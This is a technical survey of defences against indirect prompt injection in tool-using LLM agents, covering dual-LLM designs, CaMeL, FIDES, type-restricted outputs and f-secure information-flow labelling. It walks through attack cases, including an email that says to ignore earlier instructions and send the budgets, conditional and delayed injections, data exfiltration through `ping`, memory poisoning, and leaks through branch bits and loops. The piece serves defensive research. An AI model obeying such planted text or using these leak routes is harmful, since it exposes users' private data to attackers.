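# Defences against prompt injection that limit a single agent run, and what persists between runs

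## What a prompt injection can do in one agent run

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions outside the model that search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or make a payment. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model works out which tools to use and in what order. Much of the text it reads while doing the task comes from other people. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The attack is *direct* when the text comes in the user's own message and *indirect* when it reaches the agent through data, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the harder problem for agents with tools, because the agent's mistake is an action, such as making a payment, deleting a record or leaking a file. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against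 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes it as a failure of authorisation, whereas the first defences treated it as a problem of recognising bad content.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) divides a typical agent's work into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software executes the call. The result is added to the text that the model reads, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

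Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, write the same loop as a formula. If q is the user's query, sᵢ the i-th step and oᵢ the output of that step, the model M generates each new step from everything before it:

sᵢ ← M(q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

A tool executes sᵢ and returns oᵢ. A *run* is the full sequence of these steps, from the user's request to the step that ends it. The literature also calls it a rollout, trajectory or execution trace. In the formula, every earlier output feeds every later decision, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

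Wu and colleagues give an example of a prompt injection in which a user asks an agent to read the emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The agent searches the mailbox and finds several messages, including one from an attacker, Mallory, with "Budgets" in the subject line. In it, she writes that the reader should ignore earlier instructions and send her all the budgets. The model reads this email along with the genuine ones and makes an additional tool call that sends the company's figures to an outside address. Mallory only had to get an email into the mailbox, and she did not have a password or access to the agent's software.

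Planted text can take effect at a later step than the one where it enters. In another of their cases, the user wants an external file of medical studies appended to an internal file of clinical observations, and the merged file sent to a doctor. The agent joins the files without reading them, which copies the malicious sentence into the new file. When the agent opens that file to send it, the sentence takes effect and patient data go to the attacker. Planted text can also be conditional. Wu and colleagues describe a report with an instruction that applies only if the agent is about to delete something. The agent reads the report and sends it to a colleague as the user asked, without harm. But when it goes to delete the report, the last part of the request, it deletes every file in the directory. A defence that inspected only the step right after the text arrived would miss both attacks.

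### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives the system prompt, the request, the emails and its own earlier steps as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers tag each part with its source and train models to give text from tools less authority than text from users. Tests so far suggest that models don't learn this distinction reliably. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev and colleagues tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating instructions from data. They tried better prompts, automatically optimised prompts and further training, but none of these produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

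Those models are now old, but later work points to a cause that newer training has not removed. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of language models. The training texts were identical passages inside different tags, so the classifiers could learn only how the tags affect the activations. Ye and colleagues then applied the classifiers to text whose style did not match its tag. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user's message as one, even inside a tool tag. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A message as blunt as Mallory's would fail against most of the models Ye and colleagues tested, but an attacker can change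 the wording.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to show that no amount of training can close the gap completely. Take the model's internal representation of a piece of text, and compare its distribution when the text is trusted with its distribution when the text is untrusted. If both cases are equally common, even the best possible method of guessing the source from the representation errs with probability

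P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two distributions never overlap and 0 if they coincide. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. For single words the overlap is plain, since "send" has the same initial representation in the user's request and in Mallory's email. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the representation, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their result, a preprint by independent researchers, is therefore weaker than the word "inseparability" suggests, and it does not tell anyone how often a given model will fail. Its stated limits are perhaps the more useful part: it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

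SQL injection exploited the same confusion. Websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so attackers typed commands. Narisetty and colleagues recall that the cure was parameterised queries, not better recognition of malicious input. With these, the program fixes the structure of the command before inserting the input, so the database can treat the input only as a value. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, which English lacks. Perfectly separating instructions from data would also have a drawback. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, points out that agents often have good reason to act on instructions they find, such as those on a web page that explains how to use a programming interface.

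### Hardening the model or limiting the damage

Some defences try to keep the model from obeying an attacker's instructions. Some of these put markers or reminders around untrusted data, meaning any content an attacker could have written or altered. Others train the model on examples of attacks, or use a second model to detect them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes attacks that broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks were adapted to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

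Such defences can still greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges, but they do not cap the damage. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since superseded, against adaptive indirect injections in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but attackers can usually make repeated attempts, for example by sending a hundred emails instead of one.

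The other family assumes that the email has fooled the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, as a component that may do anything inside boundaries that other software enforces. The designer then minimises what a fooled model could still do, whether by fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data, labelling data and tracking where it flows, restricting tool calls with a written policy, or running tools and applications in separate compartments. A developer can use both families together, and a model that resists most attacks leaves fewer for these limits to contain.

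A policy is a set of rules, enforced by ordinary code, on which tool calls an agent may make and with which arguments. It protects only against what its author thought to forbid, and better enforcement can't fix that. For example, if the rules let the agent email anyone, a prompt injection can make it send budgets to an attacker without breaking any rule.

### Four older ideas

These defences borrow most of their vocabulary from computer security of the 1970s and 1980s.

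In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included *least privilege* among their design principles, meaning that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The budget errand requires searching the mailbox and writing to one manager, so the agent should not be able to write to strangers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had more privileges than it needed. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, a simple network test. Hidden text in a code file led it to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list its permissions beforehand,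 but an agent's job changes with every request, and somebody has to derive the permissions from a sentence of English.

A *reference monitor* enforces such permissions. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The monitor checks every access against the policy. It must be impossible to bypass, impossible for an attacker to tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it naturally belongs between the model and the tools. A language model makes a poor monitor by these standards, because nobody can verify how it will decide and an attacker can address an injection to it too.

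A *lattice of labels* is an ordered set of labels for how far each piece of data can be trusted. Any two labels have a least upper bound, or join, and combined data takes the join of its sources' labels. Wu and colleagues use two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T below U. Merging the trusted clinical file with the untrusted medical one gives T ⊔ U = U, so the merged file is untrusted, and so is everything the agent derives from it. The same rule works with more levels, such as colleagues, business partners and strangers. Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, adds a restriction on whoever reads the data. As Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents, a model that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. After opening Mallory's email, the agent could not send her the budgets. Under a strict reading, it could not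 notify the manager either, and much of the engineering in this field tries to avoid that second restriction.

*Noninterference* is the property that untrusted inputs cannot change trusted outputs. Wu and colleagues adapt it to agents. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information within the agent's reach, with the same trusted items but untrusted items that may differ in any way. The system has the property if, for every query q and every possible trace π,

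Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

The equation compares probabilities because a language model may choose different steps on different occasions. If two mailboxes differ only in what Mallory wrote, the property requires every possible sequence of steps to be equally likely with either mailbox, so she has no influence over what the agent does. She can still influence the content that the steps handle. For example, if the user asks for a summary of the mailbox, the summary can repeat a false figure from her email without violating the property.

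### How researchers measure attacks and usefulness

A proof of noninterference covers only an agent's design. Most researchers use benchmarks to test how a working agent behaves, and two appear repeatedly in this literature.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has *user tasks*, such as paying a bill, and *injection tasks*, such as sending money to the attacker, which the benchmark combines in pairs. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in an email body or a file. After the run, ordinary code checks the mailbox or bank account to see which tasks the agent carried out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The first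 version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

AgentDojo measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs (one user task and one attacker's goal) in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that notified the manager and also sent Mallory the budgets would count as a success for the attacker and a failure on utility under attack.

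*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten scenarios with 400 attack tools. An attack succeeds when the agent uses the attacker's tool, and a legitimate task counts as complete when the agent has used all the tools it requires. This check is looser than AgentDojo's, because an agent can call the right tool and still get the task wrong. The attacker in ASB can add tools to the agent's toolkit, so a simple list of approved tools ought to stop the attack. Such a list helps much less in AgentDojo, where an injection can misuse the same email function that the user's task needs.

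The attack success rate on either benchmark means little without the utility figure. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19.01%, but it completed none of the legitimate tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them but had an average attack success rate of 56.44%. Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying utility by the share of attacks that fail, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.00 × (1 − 0.5644), or 43.56%, and Mixtral zero. The scores are dated, but the pattern is still a warning that a defence can reach a very low attack success rate by making the agent useless.

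### What a guarantee for one run covers

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an AgentDojo episode as one user task paired with one injection task, with the outcome determined by the tool calls and the final state of the environment. The defences have a similar scope. A *run-level defence* is one whose guarantee covers what happens within a single run, from the user's request to the final step.

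Noninterference, as Wu and colleagues define it, holds for any query, but it takes the information at the start of the run and its labels as given. Suppose the user asks the agent to save a summary of the budget emails to a file, and Mallory's sentence ends up in the summary. The agent has followed the user's plan exactly, so the guarantee has held. If the label is lost when the agent saves the file, and next week's run loads the file as the user's own notes, the sentence becomes one of the trusted items, which have to be the same in Q₁ and Q₂. It can then steer every step of the new run while the equation is still satisfied. Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. An injection in a web page or document could plant instructions in the memory feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

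## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

One way to stop Mallory's email from steering the agent loop is to have the model choose all the steps from the user's query q before any tool runs:

(s₁ … sₙ) ← M(q)

The outputs o₁, o₂ and so on no longer appear on the right-hand side. Later steps may still use them, for example to attach a file that an earlier step found. But no text in them can add, remove or reorder steps, because the model chose the steps and their order before it read that text.

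Security researchers distinguish *control flow* (which actions happen and in what order) from *data flow* (which values pass from one action to another). A fixed plan protects the control flow, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an attacker can still alter the arguments of a planned call, or a value that decides which branch of the plan the agent takes.

### Willison's two models

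In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two instances of a language model. The privileged instance, or planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined instance reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data, and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes messages between the two.

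In his example, the user wants a summary of the latest email. The planner sends the controller an instruction to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then a request for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the result as $VAR2, and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. Throughout, the planner receives the variable names but none of the email's text. This kind of planner can still work one step at a time, but after a step that handles untrusted data, it receives only confirmation that the step has finished.

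Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the planner. Several later designs build on this exception.

Willison called his own idea "pretty bad". The protection fails if a single mistake in the controller lets untrusted text reach the planner, and every new feature is another chance to make that mistake. An injection can also trick the user. Willison imagines a summary containing a scrambled copy of private data and an offer of a monkey picture if the user pastes it into a website. The user would then leak the data without any tool call that the controller could block.

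### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they look for narrower agents that can. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns and apply them to ten imagined applications, such as a hiring assistant and a booking agent. The case studies compare designs by reasoning and include no measurements.

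The *action-selector* is the most restrictive pattern. The model translates a request into actions from a list that the developer wrote, and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Nothing in the order database can influence the model, because the model doesn't read it. A malicious request can still make the model pick the wrong action, though this does little harm if every action on the list is safe. Because the model can't read what its actions return, a file assistant built this way could run its predefined commands but would struggle to find all the documents that look tax-related. The budget errand would be impossible, since it requires reading the emails.

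With *plan-then-execute*, the agent can read what its tools return but cannot change its planned list of tool calls. If the user wants today's schedule sent to a boss named John Doe, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing John's address. An injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the body of that email, but it cannot change the recipient or send another email. The protection depends on how specific the plan is. A file assistant, for example, might commit to `find` and `mv`, which search for and move files, without fixing their arguments. An injection could then use those commands to move confidential files to a public network drive. The pattern also rules out tasks in which one result determines the next command. For example, a database agent could not try a better query after seeing that the first one's results don't answer the question.

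*Map-reduce*, named after a method of processing large datasets, gives each untrusted document to a separate model instance. Suppose the user wants this month's invoices sent to accounting. One instance per file answers only whether that file is an invoice, and a second stage gathers the matching files and sends them. A malicious file can get itself sent to accounting, which its author could also do by writing a real invoice, but it cannot affect any other file. In the hiring assistant, a CV may contain a hidden instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. Under map-reduce, that CV can inflate its own score but cannot lower the other candidates' scores. For this to work, the second stage must either run without a language model or accept only answers that software has checked, for example by confirming that each one is a number. The pattern therefore suits sorting, scoring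 and counting, but is of little use when a model has to compare several documents.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat map-reduce as a special case of Willison's *dual LLM* pattern, in which the planner can call a quarantined model whenever it needs one. Their booking agent uses quarantined instances to rate hotels, whose descriptions may include an instruction to book the most expensive suite. In the hiring assistant, the planner writes a template saying that candidate X has Y more years of experience than the others, and a program fills in the values that quarantined instances extract from the CVs. A malicious CV can cause a quarantined instance to overstate the years, but it cannot change the template's wording. The planner cannot read the untrusted data, so it cannot base its actions on the contents. For example, it could pass a bug report from one tool to another but could not see what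 the bug is.

In *code-then-execute*, the planner writes a complete program that can call tools and quarantined models. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle requests that a simple list of calls cannot express, such as telling all the user's regular collaborators about a holiday when the number of collaborators is not yet known. An attacker can still corrupt the values that the program handles. The program also cannot include steps that the planner could not have known about. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* identifies this as a basic limit of such designs, which struggle when the untrusted data itself specifies the sequence of actions, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever is on today's to-do list.

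The last pattern, *context-minimization*, deals with injections in the user's message, which may be malicious or include text copied from an attacker's website. For example, a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's request into a database query. Software then deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone, so a demand for an enormous discount cannot influence the reply at that stage. The request still affects the query, however. In a chatbot that shows passages from medication leaflets, a manipulative question cannot produce a false statement, but it can cause the model to leave out a warning about side effects. Replies are also less personal, because they reflect only the details kept in the query. The pattern does not protect against Mallory, whose text arrives in the query results, which is one reason Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining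 patterns.

### CaMeL: a program and a record for every value

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, as their example of code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Where a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model and stores its answer in a variable. An injection that fools the quarantined model can change that variable's value but cannot send instructions back to the planner.

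That would still allow a serious attack. In one program Nikolaou and colleagues discuss, the agent reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends that address a note about a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can post a false address for Bob. The program then runs exactly as the planner wrote it, and the note goes to the attacker. In 2025 Willison added a note to his post acknowledging that the CaMeL paper had found a flaw in his proposal and had described a system that addresses it.

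CaMeL attaches a *capability* to every value, which in this system is a record of where the value came from and who may read it. When the program reaches a tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their capabilities to a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy might require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source. The address extracted from the channel fails that check, because it keeps the capability of the messages it came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL in a small formal language, reaches the same result for an email. A recipient address that the quarantined model took from untrusted text is still untrusted when it reaches the "to" field. The policy tests only where the address came from, so it blocks the note even when the address really is Bob's.

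In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used machine-checked proofs to examine what these checks add. In his example, a program reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, has a quarantined model draft a reply from both, and sends the reply to the attacker. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that runs the same program but whose quarantined model always answers honestly. He counts something as a leak only if the reference agent would not also reveal it.

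Without capabilities, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, which the planned call then sends. Capabilities mark the reply as private because one of its inputs was private, so the software refuses to send it. Dongol proves that, with this check, the program leaks nothing to an attacker who sees only outgoing messages, even if the attacker fully controls the quarantined model's answers. The check also blocks a legitimate reply that contains nothing private. In this example, the planner could have avoided both problems by giving the quarantined model only the email, since a legitimate reply didn't need the notes. The proof covers one program in a simplified model of the design, not CaMeL's actual code.

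Software can also examine a complete program before anything runs, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only when each tool call comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner's program omits the approval request, the agent may spend a long time analysing a security alert and then fail at the last step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between points. A standard verification tool then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If there is one, the planner receives a description of it and repairs the program. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because the map allows every loop to run any number of times. The actual values also aren't available before the run, so CaMeL's own checks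 remain in place during it.

The separation is harder to maintain when several agents work together. If one agent copies part of an email into its request to another, the second agent's planner will read untrusted text as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an interpreter that splits each inter-agent message into a trusted instruction and a separate set of variables. The interpreter keeps any value that came from a tool out of the instruction, and the variables keep their capabilities when they reach the other agent.

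### One bit of influence over the budget errand

The budget errand is an awkward case for a fixed plan, because whether the agent should send anything depends on what the emails say. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a definition that makes the difficulty precise. Let D be the set of all states that the mailbox and files might be in. For each state d, let A(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each with a final response, that complete the task. The task is *data independent* if at least one sequence works in every state:

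⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise the task is data dependent, as the errand is. A correct sequence of calls includes a message to the manager if and only if a budget exceeds $1,000, so no single fixed list of calls is correct for both mailboxes.

A program with a branch can serve both, provided that something reads the emails and decides which branch to take. In the style of CaMeL, the planner might write:

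```
emails = search_email("budget")
over = quarantined_model("Is any budget above $1,000?", emails, bool)
if over:
    send_email(manager, "At least one budget is above $1,000.")
```

The manager's address comes from the user's own contacts. The quarantined model reads Mallory's message along with the others and may well obey it, but the third argument, `bool`, limits its answer to true or false. Costa and colleagues enforce such restrictions in FIDES, a planner from Microsoft, with constrained decoding, which lets a model generate only tokens that fit a given format. If the model can return n different answers, an attacker who controls its choice has at most log₂ n bits of influence over the rest of the program, which is one bit in Mallory's case.

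She can use that bit to send the manager a false alarm or suppress a real one, but she cannot obtain the budgets, write to the manager in her own words or make the agent contact anyone else. Whether one bit is tolerable depends on what it controls. A missed warning about $1,000 may be a nuisance, but in another program the same bit could determine whether a bank transfer goes ahead.

Borrowing from map-reduce would reduce Mallory's influence further. If the program puts the question to a separate quarantined instance for each email, and warns the manager when any answer is true, Mallory controls only the answer about her own email. She can still raise a false alarm, as she could by inventing a budget of $5,000, but she can no longer hide an overspend that someone else reported. She would have much more influence if the warning included a summary written by the quarantined model, because she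 could then dictate part of a message that the manager has good reason to trust.

The bit can also leak information. In another of Dongol's examples, the program sends the attacker the number 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives the other. Both numbers are constants the planner wrote into the program, so neither has a private capability and the policy allows both calls. But if the quarantined model has read the user's private notes along with the injection, the attacker can make its answer depend on the notes, so the number reveals one bit about them.

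Mallory gains nothing this way from the budget program, because only the manager receives the warning. If the program also sent every sender an acknowledgement whose wording depended on the branch taken, she would learn one fact about the other budgets, and she could learn another by sending a new email before each run. Loops can leak more at once. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from a security company, describes a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number indicates, so whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log. CaMeL's strict mode is intended to prevent such leaks by also recording which decisions led to each action, but Dongol's proofs do not cover it.

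### Restricting what the models may exchange

One bit is enough for the budget errand, but a planner often needs to know more about what an untrusted text says. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) developed and tested type-directed privilege separation in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their method lets the quarantined model send the planner whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false values, and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. The quarantined model may combine these into records and short lists, but it may not send free text. The structured-output features that most model providers offer enforce the format.

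This relaxes the principle of fixing the plan, because the planner chooses its next action after reading values that come from untrusted data. The argument for safety is that a number or a choice from a vetted list cannot express a new instruction. This argument is fairly convincing for small ranges, since a score from 0 to 10 carries only about 3.5 bits. An integer of unlimited length could in principle encode a whole sentence, although the sentence could do harm only if the planner decoded it. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent attacks that rely on decoding.

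They built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a defended one. The first shops in WebShop, a simulated online store where product reviews may contain injections. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. One hostile review among many can shift the median only slightly.

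The second agent arranges meetings by email with a correspondent who may be trying to extract the user's private calendar. The quarantined model reduces the email thread to a list of time slots, and the planner compares them with the calendar. A description of the meeting can also pass through, but only as a variable whose contents the planner cannot read.

The third agent, which fixes software bugs, has the most elaborate design. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category from a list of about 50, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model, which never sees the report, uses these values to write three possible repair plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge that has seen the report picks the best plan but may return only that plan's number. The planner then receives the chosen plan and the original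 values, and writes the fix.

Jacob and colleagues tested the shopping agent on 500 instructions, the scheduling agent on 100 pairs of simulated people, and the bug-fixing agent on 180 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs. The first two agents used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
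|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss in performance in the first two cases, where a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the planner needs. The bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer problems with the defence. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the explanations in the bug reports, which often matter for the repair and can't be conveyed by a list of line numbers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had predicted a similar loss in their case study of a coding agent. In their safest design, the planner received only a strictly formatted description of third-party code, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters, so it received no examples or explanations.

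The zeros in the table follow from the design, and the experiments mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. The zeros also cover only one fixed injection per agent, such as a fake safety alert telling the shopper to leave the page, or a request to create an extra file in the code repository. Jacob and colleagues place attacks that merely mislead the agent outside their threat model. An attacker could still have the quarantined model give a good product a score of zero, or get the bug-fixing agent to "repair" code that already works.

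The guarantee also depends on the developer identifying every untrusted source. The shopping planner still reads the rest of each product page directly, including the description. In the experiment, only the reviews contained injections, but on a real marketplace the seller writes the description, and a dishonest seller could put an injection there.

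## Labelling data and tracking where it flows

Fixing the whole plan in advance rules out more than it needs to. Some of the emails in the budget errand come from colleagues whom the user trusts, and an agent could safely read those before choosing its next step. Information-flow control makes this possible. Ordinary software labels each piece of data with how far the user trusts it, updates the labels as the agent combines and transforms the data, and shows the planner only the trusted part. The planner can then choose one step at a time, as in the ordinary agent loop:

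sᵢ ← M(q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, trusted(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁))

Here trusted(…) removes every untrusted item from the earlier outputs. CaMeL also keeps a record for every value, but its planner writes the program before it receives any results.

This defence does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. Wu and colleagues assume that any untrusted text could make a model that reads it do anything. Developers can therefore switch to a new model without redesigning the defence. Mallory also gains nothing from wording her email better, because the planner never reads it.

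### The parts of f-secure

In an ordinary agent, one model both chooses the steps and processes the data. Wu and colleagues' 2024 system, f-secure (short for "flow-secure"), gives these jobs to different components. The *planner* is a language model that chooses the steps and sees only trusted information. The *executor* is rule-based software that carries out the steps and can handle any data. If a step needs a language model, for example to summarise a file, the executor starts a separate instance that works like Willison's quarantined model. A *security monitor*, also ordinary software, checks every result before the planner can read it.

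At the start, the monitor loads the user's label settings. By default, it treats the user's request and information from the system's own components as trusted, and everything from outside sources as untrusted. Users can change this for particular sources, for example by trusting emails from co-workers.

The planner writes each step in a format with five fields. If the user asks for a summary of a file, the second step might look like this:

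```
Index:        2
Instruction:  Summarise the content of the file
Object:       LLM
Data_input:   {Data_output: 1}
Data_output:  A summary of the file
```

The index gives the step's position, the instruction describes the step in words, and the object is the tool or model that will carry it out. The input field holds the arguments, here only a reference to the result of step 1, which is the text of the file. The planner can pass that text to the summariser without reading it. The last field at first describes the expected result. After the step runs, the monitor adds a reference to the actual result so that later steps can use it.

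Before a step runs, the monitor checks the form of every field and asks the planner for a new step if something is wrong. The monitor then loads the listed inputs, and the executor calls the chosen tool or model, which can't read anything else or call other tools. A summariser that follows an injected instruction can therefore write a bad summary but do nothing more. If the step succeeds, the monitor stores the result and adds the step to the record of the run. If the step fails, the planner replaces it.

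Each result receives the join of its inputs' labels, so it is no more trusted than its least trusted input. A summary of an attacker's file stays untrusted even if it looks harmless. Researchers call an untrusted label that spreads this way *taint*. When the planner chooses its next step, the monitor replaces each reference with the trusted items in that result and withholds the untrusted ones. If the result contains nothing trusted, the planner receives only the reference.

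### The budget errand with labels

Wu and colleagues ran the budget errand on a mailbox with three emails. One of the user's colleagues had written that the research department's budget was $724, another had written that marketing's was $1,024, and the third email was from Mallory. The user's settings listed only colleagues as trusted.

In step 1, the planner called the search tool and asked for the first three emails in the inbox. The monitor labelled each email by its sender, marking the two colleagues' emails T and Mallory's U, and showed the planner only the two budgets. Mallory's instruction to send her all the budgets never reached the planner. In step 2, the planner wrote to the manager that marketing's budget of $1,024 exceeded the limit. In step 3, it ended the run.

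This works only if the monitor labels each email separately. A single label for the whole search result would have been T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. The monitor would then have withheld all three emails, and the planner could not have decided whether to write to the manager.

f-secure also handled the errand with the clinical file, in which the injection sits in the medical studies that the agent appends to it. The merged file was untrusted, so the planner passed a reference to it from the file reader to the email tool. The doctor received Mallory's sentence along with the patient data, but nobody else received anything.

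The same filter can make the agent miss something the user wanted. If an outside contractor reports a budget of $5,000, the planner can't read that email either, so the email can't trigger a warning to the manager. The protection also depends on correct sender labels. If a colleague forwards Mallory's message and the monitor labels the forwarded text by the colleague's address, Mallory's instruction reaches the planner as trusted text.

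### The guarantee and a gap in its proof

Wu and colleagues claim that f-secure satisfies their noninterference property for agents, meaning that if two sets of information, Q₁ and Q₂, agree on everything trusted, each possible run has the same probability under both. Their proof goes through a run one step at a time. If the steps so far are the same under Q₁ and Q₂, the planner's input is also the same, because it consists of a fixed prompt, the user's request, the earlier steps and the trusted parts of their results. Each possible next step therefore has the same probability under both.

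The executor may then read untrusted data, so the proof must also show that this cannot affect later choices. Wu and colleagues argue that it cannot because only the monitor can add steps to the record, and no tool or model can call the monitor. The join rule also labels anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, so the two cases still agree on everything trusted. The argument then repeats for the next step.

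The full proof, in the paper's appendix, does not cover failed steps. The executor cannot edit the record, but untrusted data can affect whether a step succeeds, and that determines whether the monitor adds the step to the record.

For example, suppose that the planner writes step a with probability 0.9 and step b with probability 0.1, and that both work under Q₁. Under Q₂, an attacker has corrupted a file that only step a reads, so step a always fails. The planner then tries again with the same input until it happens to write step b. If nothing limits the number of attempts, the probability that step b enters the record is

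0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.1 + … = 1

The run continues with step b 10% of the time under Q₁ but always under Q₂, even though the two sets agree on everything trusted. This contradicts the theorem as stated. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on the availability of tools and models from their threat model, and a deliberately corrupted file may count as one, but their definition of the property contains no such exception. The theorem needs the extra assumption that untrusted data never determines whether a step succeeds.

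One of their tools shows how this could happen. It appends one file to another and returns a short message reporting success or failure. The label settings mark this message as trusted because it only confirms the operation. But if an attacker supplied a file that the tool could not decode as text, the tool would return its failure message, and the planner would treat that message as trusted.

The budget search has a similar weakness. It returns only the first three emails in the inbox, so Mallory could push both genuine budgets out of the results by sending three new messages. The monitor would withhold her emails, but the planner would find no budgets and probably would not warn the manager. Costa and colleagues say more generally that f-secure in practice lets untrusted data affect the plan through *implicit flows*, where data influences what happens next without being copied.

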